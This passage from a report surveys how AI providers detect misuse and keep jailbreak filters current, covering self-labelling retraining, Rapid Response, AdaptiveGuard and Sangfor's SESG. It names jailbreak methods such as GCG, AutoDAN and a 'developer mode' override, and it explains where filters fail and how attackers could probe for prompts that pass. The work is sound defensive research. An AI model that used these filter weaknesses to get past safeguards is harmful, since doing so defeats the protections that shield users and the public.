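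Another weakness is that Claude graded each person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. To check whether this had distorted the scores, the team recalculated them without skill. The ranking of accounts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and the top six stayed in the same order.

That check shows that the ranking does not depend much on Claude's grades, but not that the grades are right. Their accuracy matters for the claim that skill is a weak guide to risk, because random errors in the grades would lower the correlation between skill and the rest of the score, which the study put at 0.28. If half the variation in the grades were random error, the true correlation would be about 0.4, which is still not strong but would make skill a more useful signal than the study suggests.

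The score has not had an independent test either. Investigators' judgements and filter scores both feed into it, and Anthropic had already investigated and publicised GTG-1002 before the study appeared. GTG-1002's score of 100 shows that the formula matches what the company already knew. A better test would score accounts before anyone knew how they would turn out, then check whether the high scorers went on to do more damage.

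The rise from 33% to 56% is the hardest result to interpret, and the study allows that better detection may explain part of it. Suppose that equal numbers of low-risk and higher-risk people misuse the service in both halves of the year:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk accounts documented | 200 | 200 |
| Higher-risk accounts documented | 100 | 255 |
| Higher-risk share | 33% | 56% |

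In these invented figures, investigators got better at finding higher-risk accounts, and that alone produced the whole increase.

More capable models could also have raised the scores, because the vulnerability component measures how much the model can help. An attacker who made the same request in both halves of the year might have scored higher in the second because Claude had improved. The danger would still have increased, but the higher score would be weaker evidence that attackers had changed. The shift towards work inside victims' networks is some evidence that attackers' behaviour did change, although better detection could also have contributed to the shift.

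### Attribution and bans

Attribution means working out which person is behind an account, and sometimes also which organisation and who pays or directs it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, after finding that the sites shared hosting. Anthropic could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles, and it found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

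Small details can help investigators work out who is behind an account. OpenAI banned accounts whose users claimed to work for a consultancy in Hong Kong, where Traditional Chinese characters are standard. Their prompts used the Simplified characters of mainland China, and the accounts were mostly active during mainland business hours. Someone could fake any one of these clues, so investigators look for several that agree. The apparent skill of an attack used to be another clue, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable because one person with AI can now run campaigns that once needed a team.

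After a ban, a determined organisation may switch accounts. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A ban can also come too late. The Next Web reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

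Banning an account also prevents the provider from learning from the user's later requests on it. If OpenAI had banned the user who wanted to discredit Takaichi as soon as the model refused, it would probably never have seen the status report. Waiting can produce better intelligence, but it leaves a suspected attacker with access to the model, which is harder to justify when the next request could do serious damage.

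### What other companies disclose

OpenAI's account of the Takaichi case is unusually detailed about a refused request. It describes the six parts of the plan, when the user asked for help and what happened afterwards. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI hides victims' details in screenshots and warns that its evidence about scams comes mainly from what the scammers typed, which it could not verify.

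OpenAI's later 2026 reports also deal with particular operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, covers two clusters of accounts that OpenAI banned. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes how investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and exposed a self-described expert community whose website was full of copied academic work.

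Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on more kinds of evidence. It combines information from Google's Gemini models with the group's own research and break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Combining these sources can link what attackers asked a model for to what they did to victims, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the report comes from Gemini's own records. Google says it limits misuse of Gemini with classifiers, protections inside the model and bans, but this list doesn't show how many requests each measure stopped.

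Microsoft describes refusals in more general terms. Its *AI as tradecraft* (2026) says that attackers use models' intended abilities as well as jailbreaks, so a log of blocked requests would capture only some of the misuse the report covers. Its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes a cycle in which each disrupted attack produces information that improves detection. Blocked-request logs inform later filters through the same cycle, but the general description gives outsiders no refused request to examine.

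Selected cases are not enough to compare the companies' filters. A comparison would require the number of requests each company received, the number it blocked, and reviewers' verdicts on samples of both the blocked and the passed requests. Companies have some good reasons for withholding details, since an attacker who knows what a filter caught can work out what it might miss. Totals and error rates for broad categories would reveal much less to attackers.

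### Sharing the findings

The value of shared intelligence depends on who receives it:

| What a provider shares | Who can use it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and network addresses | Companies' security teams | Block them and search old records for earlier contact |
| Details that link accounts | Other AI providers | Look for the same operator among their own customers |
| Techniques with ATT&CK numbers | Security teams | Check which of them their systems would detect |
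| Descriptions of malicious prompts | Other AI providers | Write test prompts and see whether their filters catch them |

The dating-app network shows why providers need to tell each other what they find. Its operators used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models to suggest replies and make pictures. Anthropic told those companies what it had found, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their app stores' reviews. Providers also receive leads from others. OpenAI began investigating one Russian influence operation in Africa after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found another through a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

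When reports use a common format, recipients don't have to translate each one. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* is a file that lists the techniques used in the GTG-1002 campaign, with a note on how the attackers used Claude for them. A security team can load it into MITRE's viewing tool and compare it with the techniques its own systems detect. The file still describes the campaign step by step, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover attacks in which AI systems link the steps themselves.

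Malicious prompts are harder to describe in a common format. An ATT&CK number can record that someone wanted malware, but not how they disguised the request. ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has entries for methods such as jailbreaks. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* used ATLAS to classify incidents and match them with defences. The incidents involved OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act across a user's computer systems.

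The label "jailbreak" covers thousands of different prompts. Another provider could test its filter more easily with the exact text of a logged prompt, but sharing that text would spread a working attack and might expose a customer's private information. Sharing a description instead reduces both risks, but the recipient then has to write its own examples.

Recipients outside the AI industry usually can't see attackers using AI. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that attackers mostly use it on their own machines. They work for Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting attacks inside networks, but the study of 832 accounts supports them, since malware writing was far more common than lateral movement. A security team that learns that attackers write malware with AI can do little about the writing and has to watch for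 the malware. Descriptions of the malware can go out of date quickly, because at least one Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it.

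## Retraining a filter on traffic it has labelled itself

Filters also go out of date because users and attackers keep changing what they send, a change engineers call drift. Piet and colleagues measured its effect by training a filter on one month of jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023 without updating it afterwards. The filter missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining on recent traffic can correct this, but each new example needs a label, and people can label only a tiny part of what a busy service receives.

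### Human labels on a chosen sample

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose which requests people would label to train its moderation filter. The team drew a large random sample of live traffic, masked personal information and scored every request with the current filter. It picked some requests for labelling at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic. It also picked requests with high scores, which were probably harmful, and requests with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain. Because the sample came from all traffic, it could include harmful requests that the filter had missed, unlike a log of blocked requests.

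Purely random selection would have wasted most of the labellers' time, since only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm. In a comparison over three rounds of about 2,000 requests each, about 40% of the requests chosen by the combined method broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the requests chosen by the combined method and 0.03% of those chosen at random, a 22-fold difference. If those percentages cover all three rounds, they represent only about 40 examples and two examples, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

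People also make labelling mistakes. Nearly everything in the sample was harmless, so high overall agreement between labellers and auditors could have hidden many of them. The auditors therefore checked ten requests labelled harmful in each category and ten that the filter had scored above 50%. The team also split its training data in two, trained a filter on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors checked some of the examples where the filter's score and the label disagreed, and if more than 30% of those labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed examples.

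Filters that OpenAI trained on public collections of labelled text did badly on the company's own traffic, where prompts were usually much longer. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* describes the same problem with a self-harm detector, which wrongly refused so many requests in real use that it was almost unusable.

### Letting the filter supply the labels

Self-labelling removes most of the human work:

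1. People label the first month of traffic, and engineers train a filter on it.
2. The filter scores the next week's requests, and its verdicts become their labels.
3. Engineers add these requests to the training set.
4. They train a new filter on the whole set.
5. They return to step 2 with the new filter.

A filter can learn new signs of an attack from prompts it has labelled itself. Suppose a well-known jailbreak tells the model to enter "developer mode", and a new version adds a story about a ship's computer. The filter detects the old phrase and labels the prompt as an attack. The next filter trains on the whole prompt, so it also learns to associate the story with attacks. If someone later drops "developer mode" but keeps the ship's computer, the new filter may catch a prompt that the old one would have missed. This works only if new attacks keep some features of old ones long enough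 for the next filter to learn the new features.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues tested the method on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They could not use a provider's own traffic because of privacy restrictions, so they reconstructed a timeline from public sources. The harmless requests came from WildChat with their real dates, and 900 of the jailbreaks came from dated posts in online communities.

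The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak templates and voted on them. The team recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 suitable templates. They treated the day when each template's votes peaked as its first appearance, then drew ten jailbreaks for every day of the period. Each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user. Novices chose templates in proportion to their total votes, and experienced users in proportion to how fast the templates were gaining votes. Suppose one template had 300 votes and gained one a day, while another had 30 and gained nine a day. A novice would choose the first 91% of the time, and an experienced user would choose the second 90% of the time. The team then paired each drawn template with a different harmful question.

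For the filter, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model. The table gives the share of jailbreaks it caught:

| Training after the first month | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the filter's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the unchanged filter missed 42 jailbreaks in 1,000 and the retrained filters missed three. Retraining on the filter's own labels worked as well as having people label every request. The gap was wider in the final month, when the unchanged filter missed 55 in 1,000 and the filter retrained on its own labels still missed three.

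The team repeated these runs ten times. The unchanged filter's results had a margin of about two percentage points either way, while the margin for the filter retrained on its own labels was less than 0.1 points. Retraining therefore has a clear advantage at the 0.1% rate, but the benefit is less certain at 1%, where the ranges overlap.

### Where self-labelling fails

The method needs a good first filter. When the team started from one week of human labels instead of a month, self-labelling could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1% at all, and the results at looser settings were mixed:

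| Retraining, after one week of human labels | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Own labels, weekly | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Own labels, monthly | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Own labels, every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Human labels, weekly | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Weekly self-labelling did slightly worse than no retraining at the 1% rate but better at 0.3%. The team ran each test only once, so a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance. The decline with longer intervals is more convincing because it appears in both columns. It also has a plausible cause, which *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) sets out in theory. When traffic changes a lot between rounds, the old filter labels the new traffic badly, and the next filter learns from those labels. The interval seems to matter less when the first filter is better. With a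 month of human labels to start from, monthly retraining still caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the final month at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining only on the requests the filter was least sure about. Retraining on all the data gave a detection rate of 99.8% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 97.8% for the most uncertain half and 96.8% for the most uncertain tenth. OpenAI had sought out uncertain requests because a filter learns a lot from human labels on them. When the filter labels the data itself, these requests are the most likely to be mislabelled, and the team concluded that the rest of the data is needed to dilute the errors.

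Retraining on hard examples helps when their labels are right. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) updated a toxicity filter mainly on likely misses, likely false alarms and borderline comments. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 71% to 85% on a collection of hate speech written to be difficult to classify. But the experiment used the true labels to find the misses. A live service wouldn't have those labels, so it would have to wait for reviewers or rely on weaker clues.

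The result also depends on the model. When Piet and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged language model, self-labelling lowered the detection rate from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, improved by one point with its own labels and by six with human ones. These were also single runs, but they suggest that the match between human and self-made labels may not hold for the cheaper filters that a provider would prefer to run on all its traffic.

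### How a wrong label reinforces itself

Suppose the ship's-computer story arrives without any familiar phrase. The filter gives it a score of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, and labels it harmless. Sixty people use the story that week, so the next filter trains on 60 copies labelled harmless and gives the story a score of 0.2. Now even a version that includes "developer mode" may pass, because the filter treats the story as a sign that a request is harmless. Retraining has reinforced the mistake, and nothing in the loop will correct it.

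*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls this confirmation bias. One of its remedies is to include a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every training batch, so that the model always trains on some correct labels.

The errors can also compound. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves an upper limit on them under certain conditions, including gradual change and a constant share of each class:

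error after T rounds ≤ e^(cT) × starting error

Here c is a constant that depends on the problem. If the error grew by 5% in each weekly round, a starting error of 0.2% would reach about 1.3% after 39 weeks. If it grew by 10% a round, it would reach about 8%. The paper gives an example in which the error does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data, but it also shows that self-labelling in small steps can do better than keeping the old classifier. A sudden attack campaign would break the condition that the share of harmful requests stays constant.

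Results from malware detection are less encouraging than those from the jailbreak data. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared ways of updating detectors as Windows and Android programs changed. On the Windows data, a detector they never retrained caught an average of 56.6% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Retraining it on its own most confident labels reduced this to about 52% at best, and to 48% when they used its labels for 80% of the new programs. Retraining with human labels for a well-chosen 10% raised the average to 85.5%, close to the 86.7% from labelling everything. On Android, self-labelling did less harm but still did not help.

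The different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with jailbreaks. A filter that catches 98% of attacks has few mistakes to copy, while the Windows detector was missing more than 40% of malicious programs. The malware work also suggests combining human labels with the detector's own. When people could label only 1% or 2% of new programs, Minnei and colleagues got better results by retraining on those labels first and then letting the improved detector label some of the rest. *MORPH* (2024) likewise found that some human labelling reduced the damage from the detector's own wrong labels, which malware researchers call self-poisoning.

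### How far the jailbreak result applies to live traffic

Self-labelling is easier on the reconstructed stream than it would be on a provider's traffic. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use 74 of the 76 templates, each about 40 times on average, with a different question each time. A filter that recognises a template the first time is likely to recognise it later too. On a real service, people may reword a template every time they use it.

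Jailbreaks also make up about 17% of the collection, so the filter's own labels look more reliable than they would be in practice. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would wrongly mark about 20 of the 19,650 harmless requests as attacks and correctly mark nearly 3,900 jailbreaks, so more than 99% of its "attack" labels would be right. On a service where only one request in 1,000 is harmful, about half of those labels would be wrong, and the errors could grow with every weekly retraining. Engineers could require a higher score to use a request as a training example of an attack than to block it, but the training set would then first lose the attacks that differ most from earlier ones.

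Piet and colleagues limited their test to general-purpose jailbreaks that fit in a single prompt, so it provides little evidence about attacks spread over several turns or tricks written for one request. They also assumed that attackers neither knew about the filter nor changed their prompts to get around it. Attackers who test the filter and keep the prompts that pass would make its mistakes much less random than they were in this experiment.

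### Judging a prompt by its effect

The team's second detector, Active Monitoring, is meant to find attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. It first runs OpenAI's moderation filter on the model's answer, and continues only if the filter finds the answer harmful. A language model then separates the prompt into the reusable jailbreak and the harmful question, which it did correctly in 95% of trials. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other questions, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends them to Mistral, a small open model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system marks the prompt as a jailbreak.

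Counting types of harm excludes prompts that are harmful but cannot be reused. For example, a long violent story might make the model ignore each inserted question and continue the violence. Ten questions would then produce ten harmful answers but only one type of harm.

On the 2023 data, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, with a false positive rate of 1%. The self-labelling filter did better on this familiar material. The order reversed when the team tried two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and GCG, which search for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful question. Neither method had appeared in the training data. The table covers only the attacks that succeeded:

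| Attack method | Caught by the self-labelling filter | Caught by Active Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

These attacks contained openly harmful questions, so the filter's low scores suggest that it had mostly learned the wording of known templates. If such an attack became popular, the filter would label most of the examples harmless and add them to its own training set.

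Active Monitoring missed many attacks because it could not separate the question from the nonsense text around it. Its 1% false positive rate would also produce many false alarms on a busy service, so Piet and colleagues thought it better suited to finding possible new threats for people to check than to retraining a filter automatically. Once analysts have confirmed a new attack, they can add examples of it to the training set. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further in a production system.

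### Noticing that the filter has fallen behind

A self-labelling filter cannot measure its own decline, because its predictions always match its own labels. Some of the 2026 work that builds on JailbreaksOverTime therefore tries to detect drift first and ask for human labels only when needed.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for a stream of attacks that no known method explains. Their detector, Persist-3, compares each prompt's representation inside the protected model with stored examples of every known method. For each method k it calculates p, roughly the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. It then combines the last ten prompts:

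evidence of a new method = the smallest, over all k, of the average of −log p

A prompt that is typical of a method, with p = 0.5, adds about 0.7 to that method's average, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. The evidence is the smallest of these averages, so it is high only if every known method fits badly. The detector raises an alarm when the evidence stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. It detected 46% of unseen sources, and an alternative that used the whole history of the stream detected 65%. Both versions start from a stream of attack prompts, so a provider would first have to separate attacks from the rest of its traffic.

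*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) leaves the filter unchanged and trains a small probe to estimate when the filter's verdicts are wrong. The system reverses verdicts that are probably mistaken, and a sustained rise in estimated errors sets off an alarm. Reviewers then label 300 examples to update the probe and another 300 to check the update. If the update fails this check, up to three further attempts are allowed. In the experiments, a language model did most of the reviewing.

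The team simulated drift by mixing in ten kinds of harm that the probe had not been trained on, with ten runs for each. The alarm went off in every run, but typically only once the new material made up about 11.5% of traffic. A real campaign could do serious damage at a small fraction of that level. The updates met the acceptance standard in 79 of the 100 runs, usually with 600 labels. That standard allowed performance to fall up to five percentage points below its level before the drift, and only 44 of the 79 updates caught more harmful material than the old probe had. In 13 runs, even labelling all the available examples was not enough.

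The provider can also cause drift. A probe that reads a model's internal numbers may stop working when the provider updates the model, even if users' requests stay the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated such updates by adding noise to the numbers or rotating them, and found that safety classifiers could collapse.

Repeated updates created another problem for Sandoval and Topcu. After each successful repair, they added the new attack to the mixture that the monitor treated as normal. In two of five sequences of campaigns, a later campaign then set off no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any examples, so the system could not tell whether the campaign was doing harm.

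## Building a training set from a few confirmed attacks

Self-labelling works badly when an attack looks nothing like earlier ones. A provider can instead start by confirming a few examples of the new attack, through human review or a slower, more accurate detector. A language model then writes hundreds of variations on these examples, called synthetic variants, and engineers retrain the filter on them within hours.

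### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this method because attackers had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of their release. The paper argued that if no filter can withstand every attack, a provider should look for new attacks constantly and block whole families of them after seeing a few examples of each.

The team tried it on six jailbreak methods: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, Many-shot Jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. For each method, a language model read a successful example, summarised how it worked and made 1,000 attempts at writing new prompts in the same style for other harmful goals. The team then retrained Llama Guard 2, an open filter that checked the prompts sent to three models, on these variants and harmless prompts from WildChat.

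Retraining with one real example of each method reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. The team had also held back an altered version of each method to imitate attackers who adapt, and the success rate of these altered attacks fell by 93.6%. The team also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. These rules worked well against the original methods but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones than retraining did.

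The synthetic variants made a large difference. When the team trained the filter on one real example of each method, repeated to fill the training set, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the original and altered methods. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants of each method, about 1.3% succeeded. Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced the success rate by about 40%, but the results did not improve steadily with model strength.

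The filter blocked only slightly more harmless prompts after retraining. But Peng and colleagues used WildChat both to train the filter and to count the harmless prompts it blocked, and they acknowledge that the filter may have partly adapted to that dataset. The increase could be larger on a service whose users write differently.

The experiment also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful attack after the model had answered. By then the attacker has the answer, so the team thought the method was better suited to preventing harms that require many exchanges than those where one answer could do serious damage.

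### Anthropic's use of the method

Anthropic adopted Rapid Response in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections to keep it from helping with biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company ranks newly found jailbreaks by severity and aims to strengthen its filters against them within days to weeks. It finds jailbreaks through slower detectors that check conversations after they happen, rewards for outside researchers, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. A later risk report from Anthropic still lists rapid response among these protections.

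Anthropic also tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its earlier filters. It split the prompts by date, generated variants of attacks from the first half and retrained the filter. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Splitting by date made the test more realistic because the filter had to stop attacks written later. But both halves came from the same testing data, and attacks from a new group of people might have differed more.

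Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days longer. The retrained filter's false positive rate on advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought generating more harmless examples of advanced biology would probably lower this rate.

With these defences in place, the company expected a highly effective, broadly applicable jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. That leaves considerable gaps, but the company also expected that someone developing a weapon would need help over weeks or months.

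Responding to an attack can take much longer than training the filter. Anthropic announced its new cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 on June 30, 2026, 18 days after the US government restricted access to the model because of Amazon's report. During that time the company was also examining the report with the government and other partners. It did not say whether it had used synthetic variants.

### Retraining when a prompt looks unusual

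Rapid Response needs someone to supply the first examples. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with *AdaptiveGuard*, which retrains a filter whenever a prompt looks unlike the filter's training data. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that was building an AI assistant for its customers.

The filter represents each prompt x as a list of numbers, f(x). It measures how far this list is from the average safe training prompt and from the average unsafe one:

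distance to class c = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for safe or unsafe prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers vary across the training data. Σ gives more weight to differences in directions where training prompts rarely vary. If the smaller of the two distances is greater than about 99% of the distances for the training prompts, the system treats the new prompt as unusual and updates a small part of the filter.

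Across ten kinds of attack, the filter reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, each using one prompt. AIM and SmartGPT needed only two, while others needed up to 38. The filter also kept most of its earlier ability, with a median F1 score of 85% on ordinary prompts, compared with 80% when the team updated the whole filter. F1 combines precision and recall in a single score:

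F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An unusual prompt may be harmless, though. The detector caught 95.5% of attacks, but its reported precision implies that it also marked about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unusual. On the service from the earlier example, with 1,000 harmful requests in a million, it would flag 955 attacks and about 35,000 harmless requests.

Yang and colleagues did not test what would happen if the filter also trained on those harmless requests. They updated it using only attacks, all of which they had made by applying known jailbreak methods to harmful prompts. A live system would need some other way to separate new attacks from harmless requests in an unfamiliar language or format.

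### How Sangfor confirms a new threat

Since April 2026, Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, China, has updated the filter it supplies to customers mainly through a system called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). A round of retraining begins when the company's security staff confirm a threat, describe it and collect at least 30 examples.

To find examples of a new jailbreak method, the staff search customer feedback, internal attack exercises, recent research papers and security forums. Harmful subjects missing from the training data are harder to notice because requests about them look ordinary. Ming and colleagues explain that Sangfor learns about these subjects mainly from its customers, such as a bank that reported that the filter let through requests for help with gambling.

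SESG also searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects. It turns each conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x), that represents its meaning, and finds the ten most similar training examples. The novelty score is the average difference between the conversation and those ten examples:

s(x) = (1/k) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))], with k = 10

The sum covers the ten nearest examples, x′. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. A new conversation's novelty score is 0.1 if all ten examples have a cosine of 0.9 with it, and 0.4 if they all have a cosine of 0.6.

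To set the threshold, SESG scores each training example in the same way, by comparing it with the rest. It keeps new conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples. Even if new traffic closely resembled the training data, about 1% of it would pass this threshold, or around 10,000 conversations in a million. SESG therefore groups similar conversations and shows the staff only groups of at least 30. The staff decide whether a group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise.

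This combination should catch some threats that a check for strange wording would miss, but Ming and colleagues do not report how many of these the novelty score found. Human confirmation also makes it harder for attackers to plant examples in the training set.

Each of these rounds began with a threat that the current filter had let through, so a log of blocked requests would not have triggered them. Sangfor had to examine the traffic that passed or hear about the failure from someone else. Blocked requests were still useful for testing, because the test sets include harmless requests that the filter had wrongly flagged, which helps show whether a new version repeats those mistakes.

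### Writing harmful and harmless pairs

A filter trained on 30 attacks written in classical Chinese, with no harmless examples in the same style, might learn to block classical Chinese. SESG therefore generates about 4,000 examples per round, half harmful and half harmless. Most rounds have 1,000 of each in Chinese and 1,000 of each in English.

For a new jailbreak method, language models first turn the confirmed examples into general rewriting rules. SESG then applies these rules to plain requests from a company collection of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Each request keeps its original label, so the filter trains on both harmful and harmless requests in the new style and must learn to tell them apart by something other than style.

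A new harmful subject requires a different approach because the harmful requests are already in ordinary wording. The models write more harmful requests by imitating the confirmed examples, and they also write harmless requests on the same subject. In the gambling category, one harmful example is a question about which betting system is more scientific, and a harmless one is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. If the harmless examples were about cooking or holidays, the filter could separate the two groups by topic and would then wrongly block discussions of gambling.

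SESG uses GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 to write the examples. Using several models makes the examples more varied and reduces the problem of a single model refusing to write some of the harmful ones.

Automatic checks then look for badly formatted or wrongly labelled examples. SESG gives the checking model specific instructions drawn from the staff's description of the threat, including exceptions for harmless uses and warnings about harmful requests that look academic. A general question such as "Is this harmful?" works poorly because a model may flag both a betting guide and a warning against gambling, or approve both.

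Other checks apply to the whole batch. For a new jailbreak method, the examples must cover all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm, and 20–30% of the harmless examples must be deliberately difficult. For a new harmful subject, all the harmless examples must be difficult and on that subject. If an example or batch fails, SESG rewrites it or adds to it instead of starting the batch again.

### Balancing the filter's mistakes

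On a new threat, the current filter usually makes one kind of mistake more than the other, either missing harmful requests or flagging harmless ones. Before Sangfor retrained it, the filter caught 42.58% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 17.79% of harmless ones. On requests with role-play framing, it caught 97.38% of the harmful ones but wrongly flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones.

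SESG runs the current filter eight times on every new example. An example counts as hard if the filter gets it wrong in any run or if its average confidence is 80% or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones so that the next filter does not train only on difficult cases. It adds at most one easy example for every two hard ones on the label the filter handles better, and at most one for every four on the other label.

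The totals for the gambling round imply roughly these numbers:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hard examples, all kept | 1,520 | 560 |
| Easy examples kept | 380 | 280 |
| Total for training | 1,900 | 840 |

The hard examples alone have 2.7 harmful requests for every harmless one. Adding easy examples at these rates lowers the ratio to about 2.3. If the two rates were swapped, the ratio would rise to almost 3.3, and the filter would be even more likely to flag anything about gambling.

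Ming and colleagues tested these choices by retraining the filter in several ways. The table gives F1 scores out of 100:

| Training examples | Gambling | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 97.32 | 98.46 |
| Hard examples only | 90.06 | 89.37 |
| Hard examples, with the two rates swapped | 94.00 | 97.26 |
| SESG's selection | 98.61 | 98.44 |

By these scores, keeping only the hard examples lowered performance by 8 to 9 points. The gambling result fits the team's reported error rates, but the role-play result doesn't. For role-play, the team gives 89.37 as both the detection rate and the F1 score. With the reported false positive rate and test set size, that detection rate would give an F1 score of about 93.6, so the loss on role-play may have been closer to five points.

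Training on SESG's selection worked slightly better than training on all 4,000 examples in one round and about as well in the other. Its main benefit seems to be that training takes less compute, since it used 2,740 examples in the gambling round and 2,235 in the role-play round. Sangfor keeps the selected examples for later rounds, so the smaller selection reduces compute in those rounds too.

### The deployment test

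Sangfor trains each new version of its filter from the same base model, using the new examples and the data kept from all previous rounds, instead of continuing to train the filter already in service. If a round goes wrong, the company can discard the result without carrying its errors into the next version.

SESG then tests the new version on the new threat and all the earlier ones. What happens next depends on the F1 scores:

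| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| New threat below 90 | Generate more data |
| New threat at 95 or above, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Correct the filter with further training, then test again |

The further training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The filter answers each example eight times, and training rewards correct labels and penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. If a version fails the test twice, people take over.

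Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe needed this extra stage. It raised the score for classical-Chinese rewriting from 92.65 to 96.65 and for role-play framing from 93.46 to 98.44. In the role-play round, it also raised the score on every earlier threat. But the score on mathematical-symbolic obfuscation, which the filter had not yet trained on, fell from 73.19 to 68.67.

An F1 score of 95 allows many wrong blocks. The gambling test set has 357 harmful requests and 399 harmless ones. A filter that caught every harmful request could wrongly flag 37 of the harmless ones, or 9%, and still reach that score. These harmless requests are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so the filter would probably do better in normal use. A separate limit on false positives would still protect harmless users better.

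The rule for earlier threats also allows scores to decline gradually, because SESG compares each version only with the one before it. A score could fall by five points in one round and another five in the next, and the rule would not block either deployment. This did not happen in the reported rounds. The score for classical-Chinese rewriting was 96.65 after its own round and 96.24 five rounds later.

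### Two months of new threats

Sangfor's staff had previously managed to add protection against three or four new threats a month. Between April and June 2026, the company needed to add protection against 15, and SESG succeeded with 14. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG failed on it twice because the models that wrote the examples were weak in such languages, and the security staff took over.

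Staff spent about two hours on each round. Generating the examples took five hours, checking and selecting them took three, and training took six. With the staff time, that made 16 hours. Rounds that needed GRPO took 24 hours. The older process of repeated labelling and training took 40 to 90 hours. These times don't include how long a threat went unnoticed before a round began, and Sangfor still reviews each release before customers get it.

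Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the 15 threats. The table gives F1 scores for Sangfor's filter and for AdaptiveGuard, which the team ran for comparison:

| Threat | Original filter | After its own round | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
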